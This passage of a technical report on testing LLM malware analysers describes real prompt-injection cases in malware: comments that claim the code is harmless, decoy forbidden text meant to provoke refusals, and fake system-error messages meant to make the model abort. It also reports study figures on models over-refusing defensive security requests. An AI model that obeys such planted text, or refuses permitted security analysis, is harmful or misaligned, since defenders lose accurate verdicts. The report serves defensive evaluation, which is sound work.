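Publishing the budget helps readers judge how hard the attackers tried. For an LLM analyser, this means reporting the number of attempts per sample, the cost of model calls, and the attackers' number, experience and hours. It also means reporting what feedback the attackers received and whether they could practise on a private copy of the tool. Tramèr and colleagues add that researchers should explain how they found an attack and which others failed, because later testers learn little about finding new attacks from the final successful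 one alone.

Average effort can also mislead when it covers only successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries before the first success, which was 13 for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians exclude cases in which the search never succeeded, which for GPT-5 Mini with MELON were the hardest 29%. A curve showing the share of all cases in which the attack has succeeded after each number of queries avoids this problem.

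### Checking apparent successes

An attacker that optimises a score may find a way to raise it without defeating the tool. While testing StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model could score highly just by repeating text, so a high score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. They checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none depended on a scoring error. In their competition, the automatic scoring sometimes failed, and human judges settled appeals.

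Using a language model as the judge adds another source of error. Rando and colleagues note that such judges may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, and that an attack can fool the judge along with the defender. A defence can score perfectly by using the same judge internally and blocking whatever that judge flags. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues combined a model's judgement with a program that checked the agent's actions. They chose the pass mark for the model's judgement from experience in earlier competitions and did not test it on the new data.

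LLM analysers have an advantage here because a verdict of "benign" or an approved pull request is easy to recognise. Confirming that the approved sample is still dangerous is harder, because an attacking model may win approval by repairing the vulnerability or breaking the malware. The scoring program in *Adaptive Adversaries*, for instance, could count approval of repaired code as a successful attack.

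## What attackers have tried against tools in use

The attackers in these tests were researchers, paid competitors or language models. Real malware has also contained text meant for AI analysers since at least January 2025. Public reports describe attempts to exploit three weaknesses. A model may follow instructions or accept assurances in the file it examines, it may refuse to answer when the file contains forbidden material, and it can read only a limited amount of text.

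### Instructions and assurances

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a script that opens a remote connection for an attacker. A comment at the top, addressed to AI systems, describes the script as doing only harmless arithmetic. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes FRUITSHELL as the first of four such malware families that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has tracked. Talos has 84 samples from these families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first reached VirusTotal, its comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

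The first widely reported case was a malware prototype that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The security company Check Point described it that month. The program contained text instructing the model analyzing it to abandon its instructions and report that it had found no malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored this text and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished; for example, it printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point could only speculate about why the author had included the text.

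Koi, another security company, found a similar assurance in a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and other secrets from developers' computers. Koi says it does not know whether the text ever fooled a security tool.

In March 2026, Cloudflare was investigating a surge in scripts that customers used to run VPN and proxy services on its network. During routine analysis, its threat intelligence team found one containing thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate. The discovery led Cloudflare to experiment with comments in other scripts. The company does not report whether the original script got past its own AI system.

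### Provoking a refusal

In June 2026, attackers began using a model's safety rules against it. Several security companies found the technique in Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that steals developers' credentials and spreads through software packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that one wave, which the security company Socket detected on 8 June, affected 37 package files across 19 PyPI packages. The malicious JavaScript began with a long comment that had no effect when the program ran.

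Accounts of the text's purpose differ. Zscaler, relying on StepSecurity's analysis, describes an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis that found fake system instructions and material on forbidden subjects, and listed refusal as one possible result. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, describes an npm sample whose text contains no request for a clean verdict and seems designed only to provoke a refusal. The campaign may have used more than one text, so a tester needs to identify the exact file, not just the campaign.

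Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the npm sample to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude refused as a chatbot, through its programming interface and as a coding agent. Gemini's answer was blocked through the programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and flagged both the planted text and the malicious code. In some blocked cases, the model began to describe the malware before a safety filter replaced its answer.

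This is the strongest public evidence that a real sample can stop some models from giving a verdict. It is weaker evidence that the planted text was responsible. Cohen reports no runs without that text, so the malicious code alone might have triggered the safeguards. Cohen also does not report how often each result recurred, and notes that results will change as companies adjust their safeguards.

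The security company ESET found another attempt in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner stop before it reached the malicious code. Markovic (2026) reported the finding on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, and ESET published a longer account in September 2026.

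ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. That is plausible, since the group's malware had also checked for common analysis tools in other recent attacks. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the attackers may have included it without knowing what the target used. ESET reports no test of the comment's effect.

### Filling the context and faking a fault

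ESET also mentions an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window so that the code would not fit. The length of Cloudflare's scripts may have helped them too, although the wording of the notices suggests that their author was mainly trying to persuade.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes an implant for Apple computers, probably North Korean, that reached VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. It contained 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures. Their format imitated the markers that a triage tool might use to separate its own messages from the file's contents. The apparent aim was to make the session look as if it was failing, so that the model would abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS examined the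 implant's code but reports no test of the messages on a model.

### Evidence of intent and evidence of success

The planted text is good evidence of what the attacker wanted, because it usually serves no other purpose, but there is much less evidence that it worked.

| Case | Found by | Intended effect | Reported test on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows prototype, June 2025 | Check Point Research | Clean verdict | Two models ignored the text |
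| npm package imitating a programming tool | Koi | Clean verdict | None |
| Proxy script, March 2026 | Cloudflare | Clean verdict | Similar text in other scripts |
| Apple implant, May 2026 | SentinelLABS | Aborted or shortened analysis | None |
| Shai-Hulud npm sample, June 2026 | JFrog (Cohen) | Refusal | Some setups gave no verdict |
| UAC-0099 script, August 2026 | ESET | Refusal | None |

None of the six cases in the table has all the evidence needed to show that planted text defeated a tool in use. An investigator would need the tool's original verdict on the file, a record of what happened next, and the result of running the same version of the tool on the file without the text. If the tool still cleared the file, the text was probably not the reason.

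Other signs of success can be misleading. The almost 17,000 downloads of the package that Koi found are weak evidence that its text fooled scanners. A public project had flagged an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and npm had left the package available for nearly two years. VirusTotal's conventional engines still did not detect the Apple implant on 23 June 2026, but this does not show that the implant's fake messages worked, because they were aimed at language models.

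Later summaries can also report an attacker's aim as a result. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the Apple implant causes AI tools to misinterpret or abort analysis. SentinelLABS had reported only that this was the aim. A count of successful attacks based on this entry would include one that nobody had demonstrated.

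In a broader estimate from Talos, Fetterman reports that the best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted in about 35% of test runs. That rate is high enough to matter to an attacker who can add the text for free. But other techniques did worse, and test runs do not show how often attackers have succeeded against companies' own tools.

### What field reports cannot measure

Successful attacks are less likely than failed ones to become public cases. Suppose attackers add misleading text to 1,000 malicious files, and a tool clears 300 of them because of it. If researchers examine only the files the tool flagged, every case they publish will be a failed attack, and the same would be true if the text had worked on only 30 files. A successful attack is discovered only when something else exposes the malware, and even then the investigator may not know that an AI tool had cleared it.

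Researchers also find the kinds of attack they look for. Koi found the npm package with a detection system it had trained to recognise text that tries to manipulate AI tools. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a search toolkit that Talos uses. The toolkit has up to 24 filters, which search information about files, such as extracted text and sandbox behaviour, without downloading the files. One filter looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems.

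That is a sensible way to find obvious attempts, but it cannot show how common subtler ones are. Without addressing the model, an attacker might give functions reassuring names or rearrange the code until the model judged it harmless. Even a crude attempt could be missed, since the part of the UAC-0099 comment that Markovic quotes does not mention AI. Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable, but a search still has to distinguish it from the other readable text in a file, which is harder when the wording is new.

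Public cases cannot provide an attack success rate because there is no count of all attempts. Even the number of known attempts depends on what counts as one attempt. The June wave on PyPI could count as 37 files, 19 packages or one campaign. Counting attackers is harder still, because someone published the worm's source code on 12 May 2026 and anyone could then reuse it. For this reason, Zscaler is uncertain who was behind the later waves.

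The growing number of reports since 2025 may reflect more attacks, more copying or more searching. Talos released its toolkit publicly in September 2026, which could lead to more discoveries even if attackers do nothing new. The dates are those of discovery or publication. FRUITSHELL came before Check Point's prototype, which Check Point described as the first attempt of this kind.

### Turning a case into a test

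A public case is most useful in an evaluation as a dated regression test. The tester keeps the exact file, its hash, the date the file first appeared and the date someone first described the attack. Public records can supply some of this. OSV's *Malicious code in ppkt2synergy (PyPI)* (2026), for example, gives the package's version number and the dates the record first appeared (6 June) and changed (9 July). It also mentions text designed to trigger refusals, but attributes that text to a file in a different package from the same campaign. A tester who saved only the package named in the title might therefore miss the text they wanted to test.

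The original file alone does not explain a failure. The tester can learn more by running several versions through the complete tool:

| Version | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original malicious file | Whether the tool handles the known case |
| The same file without the planted text | Whether the text caused the failure |
| A harmless file with the planted text | Whether the tool judges the code or only reacts to the text |
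| The malicious file with the text reworded or moved | Whether the tool depends on the published wording or position |

The harmless version matters because security researchers' own test files may contain such text. Cohen's advice to treat the text as a warning sign would suggest sending every such file to a person. A company may still decide to do that, but it should know how many harmless files it affects. Cohen also argues that a filter that checks the whole file will react wherever the text appears, whereas an agent that reads in order may stop early only if the text comes first.

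Old cases remain worth running because attackers may reuse malware after defenders have published a description of it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases, after a gap of 111 days. The payload had got past npm's malware scanning, though this was not specifically a failure of an LLM analyser. The dates also show which models may have been trained on descriptions of an attack.

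A case can also reveal a type of failure that an evaluation has left out. The June packages showed that a test recording only "malicious" and "benign" verdicts is incomplete, because an attacker might benefit from getting no verdict. The Apple implant is a reason to test tools with false messages about their own condition. In Cloudflare's study, some models returned garbled text that an automated system could not use when there were 1,000 or more comments. For each type of failure, testers can prepare new examples with different wording instead of relying on the public one.

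Passing all the known cases is still a low standard. As far as the reports show, no attacker revised these texts against the particular tool under test, and some copied an existing comment. In the code-review study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, fixed claims almost never won approval, but text revised in response to the reviewer nearly always did eventually. An adaptive test can start from a public case, but the simulated attacker also needs to be free to change the text or the surrounding code when the first version fails.

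## Scoring attacks, refusals and uncertainty

Fixed and adaptive tests both produce a list of verdicts from before and after the attack. There are several ways to score that list, and they can give very different results.

### Success rates and their denominators

Suppose a tool detects 90 of 100 malicious files. An attacker then alters all 100, and the tool clears 28, including the 10 it had already missed. The attack therefore changed only 18 verdicts.

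The attack success rate normally covers only the samples that the tool detected before the attack, which here gives 18 out of 90, or 20%. Dividing by all 100 files gives 18%, which counts the 10 files the tool had already missed as failed attacks. Counting all 28 cleared files as successes gives 28%, which attributes those 10 misses to the attack. The 20% figure measures the attack's effect on working detections but not how much malware the tool misses without an attack, so a report also needs the recall before and after the attack, here 90% and 72%.

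Many tools have more than two verdicts, so the tester also has to define success. Choi and colleagues use two measures:

strict success rate = files changed from malicious to benign / files malicious before the attack

soft success rate = files changed from malicious to any other verdict / files malicious before the attack

On 35 Windows files, the strict rate was 85.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for both GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The soft rate was 88.6% for Gemini, 71.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 42.9% for Claude. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude therefore look equally robust by the strict measure but not by the soft one. How much the soft measure matters depends on how the tool handles "suspicious" files. The attacker gains little if an analyst reviews the file within minutes, but the malware may have time to cause harm if the file waits in a queue for days.

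The soft rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude are flawed because Choi and colleagues scored all three models on the 35 files that Gemini had called malicious before the attack. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both before and after the attack. Any of those nine that are among the 35 count as soft successes, although the attack did not change the verdict. Each model's rate should be calculated over the files that the model itself called malicious before the attack. The strict rates of zero do not have this problem, because neither model cleared any of the 35 files.

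### Several attacks on the same samples

Now suppose the tester tries two attacks on the 90 detected files. Each gets 18 files cleared, and nine files are in both groups.

| Result | Files | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared under attack A | 18 | 20% |
| Cleared under attack B | 18 | 20% |
| Cleared under at least one (18 + 18 − 9) | 27 | 30% |
| Still detected under both | 63 | 70% |

Each attack alone succeeds on 20% of the detected files, while an attacker who can try both succeeds on 30%. The combined rate depends on how much the attacks overlap, and could range from 20%, if both worked on the same files, to 40%, if they had none in common. A tester therefore has to keep each attack's result for each file.

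Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) call the last row of such a table *Complete Resistance*, the share of originally detected samples that the tool still detects under every attack in the test. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, they measured it for six detectors on 5,000 C and C++ functions labelled vulnerable, using five kinds of edit intended to leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

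The evaluation tested all six detectors with attacks prepared on another model. For three detectors whose parameters were accessible, it also used attacks prepared on the detector itself. The false positive rates come from 500 harmless functions without any attack.

| Detector | Recall before attack | Complete Resistance, attacks from another model | Complete Resistance, attacks tuned to the detector | False positive rate |
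|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 70.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.3% | 9.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.6% | Not tested | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | Not tested | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | Not tested | 54.4% |

CodeAstra flagged 3,454 of the vulnerable functions before the attacks, and only four of those detections survived all five tuned attacks. GPT-5-mini did much better than the others, but it was never tested against attacks tuned to it, and tuning can greatly increase an attack's success rate. Against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, one kind of edit succeeded 26.9% of the time when prepared on a smaller model and 92.6% when prepared on the detector itself.

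Complete Resistance also depends on the list of attacks. Adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so GPT-5-mini's 56% is an upper limit on its score for any larger set that includes these five attacks. Two tools' scores are comparable only if both were tested against the same attacks.

### Robustness and false alarms

A tool that flags everything has a Complete Resistance of 100% but is useless. Every robustness score therefore needs a false positive rate measured with the same model version, prompt and alarm threshold.

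The rates in the table affect how to interpret the other columns. CodeAstra flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 70.0% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts provided almost no information even before the attacks. GPT-5-mini flagged more than half of the harmless functions, and a general tendency to flag code may explain some of its resistance. That tendency can't explain all of it, because CodeAstra flagged even more harmless code and resisted far less. StarCoder2's recall of 99% could mean that it detects vulnerabilities very well or that it flags nearly everything, and we can't tell which without a false positive rate.

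Sun and colleagues also applied their edits to harmless functions that five of the detectors had correctly cleared. The detectors still cleared all of them, which the researchers take as evidence that the edits specifically hide vulnerabilities. But the edits were designed to push verdicts towards "benign", and these functions already had that verdict. A better check would use harmless functions that the detectors had wrongly flagged. If those changed to "benign" as often as the vulnerable ones, the edits would be shifting verdicts whether or not the code was vulnerable.

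### Refusals, errors and timeouts

A tool may return no verdict because the model refuses, the software cannot read its answer, or the analysis runs out of time. Sun and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as resistance, because in their scenario the attacker needs a "benign" verdict. Choi and colleagues ranked "unknown" just above "benign", because an abstention triggers no immediate action. Each choice suits a particular kind of tool, and Sun and colleagues' choice hardly affected their results because over 99.9% of answers were readable. But some attackers now try to provoke refusals, and a test that counts every refusal as resistance would score these attacks as failures even when they succeed.

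The effect of a missing verdict on recall depends on what the tool does with the file. Suppose a tool examines 100 malicious files, flags 80, clears five and gives no verdict on 15. Of 100 harmless files, it flags four, clears 90 and gives no verdict on six.

| Files without a verdict | Malicious files stopped | Harmless files stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The tool blocks them | 95 | 10 |
| A person reviews them | 80 to 95 | 4 to 10 |
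| The tool lets them through | 80 | 4 |

The same outputs give a recall of 80% if the tool lets the 15 undecided malicious files through and 95% if it blocks them. If a person reviews the undecided files, the result depends on that person's accuracy, and the report should include the workload, here 21 of 200 files. Leaving the undecided files out of the calculation gives a recall of 80 out of 85, or 94%, even if the tool lets all 15 through.

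In the test by Saul and colleagues, only three of 500 malicious files went without a verdict, so the choice hardly mattered. Refusals can be much more common. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, including 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities.

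These figures should not be applied directly to current analysers, because the three models date from 2024, the requests came from people using a chat assistant, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. Requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, had a refusal rate of 21.8%. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused requests, the rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. A developer who adds such a statement to an analyser's prompt to prevent refusals could therefore be causing more of them, which is worth testing in any tool.

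Errors can also distort a comparison by removing samples from it. In Thornton's study of misleading comments, errors left 75 usable pairs out of 100 for Perplexity's model. If failures are more common on long or difficult files, the remaining pairs will make the tool look better than it is. Refusals, errors and timeouts have different causes and remedies, so testers should count them separately. If the tool retries automatically, testers should score the final outcome and record the number of retries.

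### Paired tests and confidence intervals

McNemar's test can also compare two success rates on the same samples. Choi and colleagues used it to evaluate a defence that adds an instruction to treat text in the file as unverified claims. Gemini labelled 29 of the 35 attacked files "benign" without the instruction and 15 with it. Fourteen files were labelled "benign" only without the instruction, and none only with it, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

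The totals alone do not determine this result. The same 29 and 15 could come from 19 changes in one direction and five in the other, which would give a p-value of 0.007. That would still be strong evidence of an effect, but the instruction would have made the verdict worse on five files.

A p-value does not measure how often the attack still succeeds. With the instruction, the success rate was 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 59%. The defence clearly helped, but 35 files are too few to tell whether the attack would succeed on just over a quarter of similar files or on more than half.

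An attack's success rate is also uncertain when every trial fails. If the true success rate is p, the probability of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so zero successes in 100 trials allows a true rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives a limit of about 8% for the 35 files on which GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude had strict success rates of zero. For n trials, the limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

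### What repeated runs add

Running a tool ten times on each of 100 files produces 1,000 verdicts but not 1,000 independent trials. If the tool always gives the same verdict on the same file, the extra 900 runs add no information about how it would perform on other files. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for related results. These can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating them.

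With m runs per file and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same file, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten runs that always agree, ρ is 1 and the factor is about 3.2. A measured recall of 90% could then appear to have a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points when the correct margin is about ±6. Verdicts on malware from one family, or on functions from one project, can be correlated in the same way.

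Whether more runs help depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, separates accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population they represent. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the fixed set very precisely, but accuracy on the wider population remains uncertain because a different selection of items would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test set but not in the wider population. More runs help a company check whether an update broke anything on its stored samples. A buyer who wants to know how a tool will handle next month's malware needs an estimate for the wider population, which new files usually improve more than new runs do.

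The tester also has to prepare the attack more than once, because rerunning only the detector can miss most of the variation in the attack's success rate. When Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times at a higher randomness setting, the combined success rate of the attacks varied by less than one percentage point. When they instead prepared one attack on CodeAstra three times, each time from a different set of functions, its success rate averaged 80.7% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

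The denominator can depend on chance. If a tester selects the files that a tool detected in a single run, some will be borderline cases that the tool would miss in the next run without any attack. Suppose five of the 90 detected files change to "benign" when the tester resubmits them unchanged. If an attack gets 18 of the 90 cleared, its effect is then well below 20%.

### From one attempt to many

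If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a different quantity from the success rate for the best of many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that reported a success rate of 89% for a method with 392 attempts per request and 31% for a method with one. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

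Real attempts are rarely independent, so a tester cannot calculate the result of many attempts from the average result of one. Suppose two tools each let through 1% of malicious files on the first attempt. The first tool has a 1% chance of letting through any file on each attempt, so after 100 attempts per file it has let through about 63% of them. The second always lets through the same 1% of files and blocks the rest, so after 100 attempts per file it has still let through only 1%.

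Most tools probably fall somewhere in between. In CAISI's test, the success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost exactly 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models. The average success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness, because requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working each time.

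Differences between files can only make the result lower than the simple formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each response can make it higher, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. A defender who remembers earlier submissions can lower it again. The tester therefore has to run the attempts and report the measured success rate with the number of attempts.

### Errors in the scoring

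Confidence intervals do not cover mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such mistakes affect the average measured rate:

measured rate = h × true rate + e × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of real successes that the scoring recognises, and e is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the scoring is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the scoring makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. They recommend checking the scoring separately for each system and each method of attack.

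The most likely mistake in scoring attacks on an LLM analyser is to count a success when the analyser clears a file that no longer works as malware. This matters most when real successes are rare. If an attack truly succeeds on 1% of files, and the check wrongly counts 3% of the failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 4%. Testing more files would not correct this error, but it would make the tester more confident in the wrong rate.

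## Repeating the evaluation as samples, tools and attacks change

Even a carefully scored test measures only one version of a tool against one set of samples and one set of attacks. All three will change, so a company that relies on an LLM analyser has to keep testing it. The following cycle combines recommendations from several published works.

1. Record the exact system. Evertz and colleagues ask for the model's version identifier, how and when the tester accessed it, the prompt, the settings and any later processing of the output. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, treat a tool's engine, rules, method of reading code and time limits as a single "detector condition", because a change in any of them can alter the result.
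2. Collect new malicious and harmless samples. Evertz and colleagues prefer samples from after the model's training cut-off, and Pendlebury and colleagues recommend regularly reassessing what share of them should be malware.
3. Score the tool on the unaltered samples. Tang and colleagues report the false positive rate next to F1, and count failed and incomplete runs separately.
4. Replay old attacks. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent regression set as well as on fresh samples.
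5. Run a fresh adaptive test, in which the attacker responds to the new version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security-relevant events, and lists attack testing that takes account of updates among the field's open problems.
6. Publish the results with the test dates and the attackers' budget, including the attacks that failed, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend.

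### Why the exact system matters

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that people commonly evaluate AI coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. The software around the model can therefore cause a failure that appears to come from the model. Reports often do not identify even the model precisely.

Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hate speech with different GPT-4 snapshots. The original paper had named its model only as GPT-4, but the results depended on the snapshot. Recall was 82% with a snapshot from June 2023 and 41% with one from January 2024, while precision rose from 87% to 96%. The later snapshot applied a stricter definition of hate speech.

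In a second experiment, they gave each model a key, told it to keep the key secret, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo's November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% against its January 2024 snapshot. Anyone who relied on the earlier result after the update would have underestimated the risk more than threefold.

Models that anyone can download also vary in their compression. *Quantisation* reduces the memory a model needs by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on quantised models from two distributors, Ollama and TheBloke. The table shows the attack success rates.

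| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 70% | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67% | 58% | 63% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 2% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 14% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32% | 17% | 10% | 21% |

The strongest compression made CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 much easier to attack, but made Ollama's Llama 2 slightly harder to attack. Attacks on the 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B succeeded 15% of the time with one distributor's copy and 58% with the other's, so the model name and bit width don't fully describe what was tested.

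These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and neither task involved malware. More recently, in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared three successive releases from each of seven model families. They had 32 models write code for 119 tasks, 100 times per task, and tested whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. In every family, the newest release wrote working, secure code more often than the first.

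Some weaknesses returned, however. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of flaw most common overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated a flaw in which a program runs untrusted input as code, but it returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro. De Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks after every model change.

Resistance to attack can also fall after an update. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that most of this gain was lost in the next minor release. None of these studies follows an LLM analyser through successive updates, so they are a reason to retest one but can't be used to estimate how much its results will change.

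### A worked example

Suppose a company tests two versions of an LLM analyser. The hypothetical figures show recall on malicious files. The attacks in the last two rows use the same June files as the second row.

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| January files | 92% | Not tested |
| June files | 84% | 90% |
| June files with replayed attacks | Not tested | 88% |
| June files with a fresh adaptive attack | Not tested | 55% |

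Each useful comparison changes one thing:

| Comparison | Change in recall | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, January to June | −8 points | The samples |
| June files, version 1 to version 2 | +6 points | The tool |
| Version 2, before and after replayed attacks | −2 points | Old attacks added |
| Version 2, before and after the fresh attack | −35 points | Attacks developed against version 2 added |

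A reader who saw only "92% then 90%" would probably think that little had changed. They would not learn that version 1 had lost eight points on newer files, that the update recovered only six of them, or, most seriously, that an attacker who adapts to version 2 can reduce its recall to 55%. If the attack never turned a miss into a detection, it succeeded on 35 of every 90 files that the tool had detected, or 39%.

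If the company had only replayed attacks, version 2 would have looked robust. The company cannot tell how much of the further 33-point loss came from the attacker learning from the tool's responses without a control attacker that gets no feedback.

The table does not show whether the update made the tool easier or harder to fool, because nobody attacked version 1. If an equally well-funded attacker had reduced version 1 to 40%, the update would have made the tool harder to fool. If the attacker had only reduced it to 70%, the update would have made the tool easier to fool, despite its better score on unaltered files. To find out, the company has to test version 1 against such an attacker while that version is still available.

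The eight-point fall is also hard to interpret because the June files may come from different sources or families. In a study of conventional vulnerability scanners, Tang and colleagues addressed a similar problem by keeping the mix of projects the same when comparing code from different years. The 2024 release of one scanner, CodeQL, had a lower average F1 score on the later code whether the years were one or nine apart. Two releases of another scanner, Infer, scored higher on the later code at every gap, so the results don't establish a general rate at which tools age.

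The six-point gain could hide losses too. *RADE* proposes a simple count of changed outcomes:

D = P[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the two versions' outcomes on sample x. With 100 June files, version 2 might detect six that version 1 missed and miss none that version 1 detected, so D would be 6%. If it instead detected 16 that version 1 missed and missed ten that version 1 detected, D would be 26%. A changed outcome is not necessarily an error, but the ten newly missed files would be worth inspecting because they might all belong to one family that version 2 no longer detects. Repeated runs would show how many of the changes are random.

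Finally, version 2 may catch more malware only because it flags more files of every kind, including harmless ones. Between CodeQL's 2021 and 2026 releases, recall rose from 7.1% to 20.7% and F1 more than doubled, but the false positive rate rose from 7.5% to 21.3%. The newer release was no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. Tang and colleagues counted any warning in the relevant files as a detection, so these figures do not show how often CodeQL found the actual flaw. The company in the example needs to run both versions on harmless June files to check for a similar rise in false positives before it concludes that the update is an improvement.

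### When to test again

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers for action by model providers. Providers would have to fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its measured abilities or refusals, and update its documentation after a smaller drift in its responses to a fixed set of prompts. They would also have to disclose a change to a component, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the tools available to the model.

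A company that uses an LLM analyser can treat all three as reasons to retest. It also has reasons a provider would not know about, such as a change to its own prompt, a newly published attack or a new kind of file in its queue. If the model and the prompt change together, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing each change separately before testing the combination. Testing only the combination could miss a decline in the model if a better prompt makes up for it.

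The model behind a product name can change without notice. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months, while the underlying system went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

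*AI Assurance* recommends running regression tests continuously, not only at release. It is hard to tell whether a difference between runs reflects a real change. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but a single failure could also be random. Testers can better decide when to repeat the full evaluation if they keep a stored set of samples and know how much its results vary from run to run.

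### Public and private test sets

A public test set lets outsiders check a result and compare tools. But like a fixed set of attacks, it loses value as developers tune their tools to it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, and recommends holding some items back for later evaluations.

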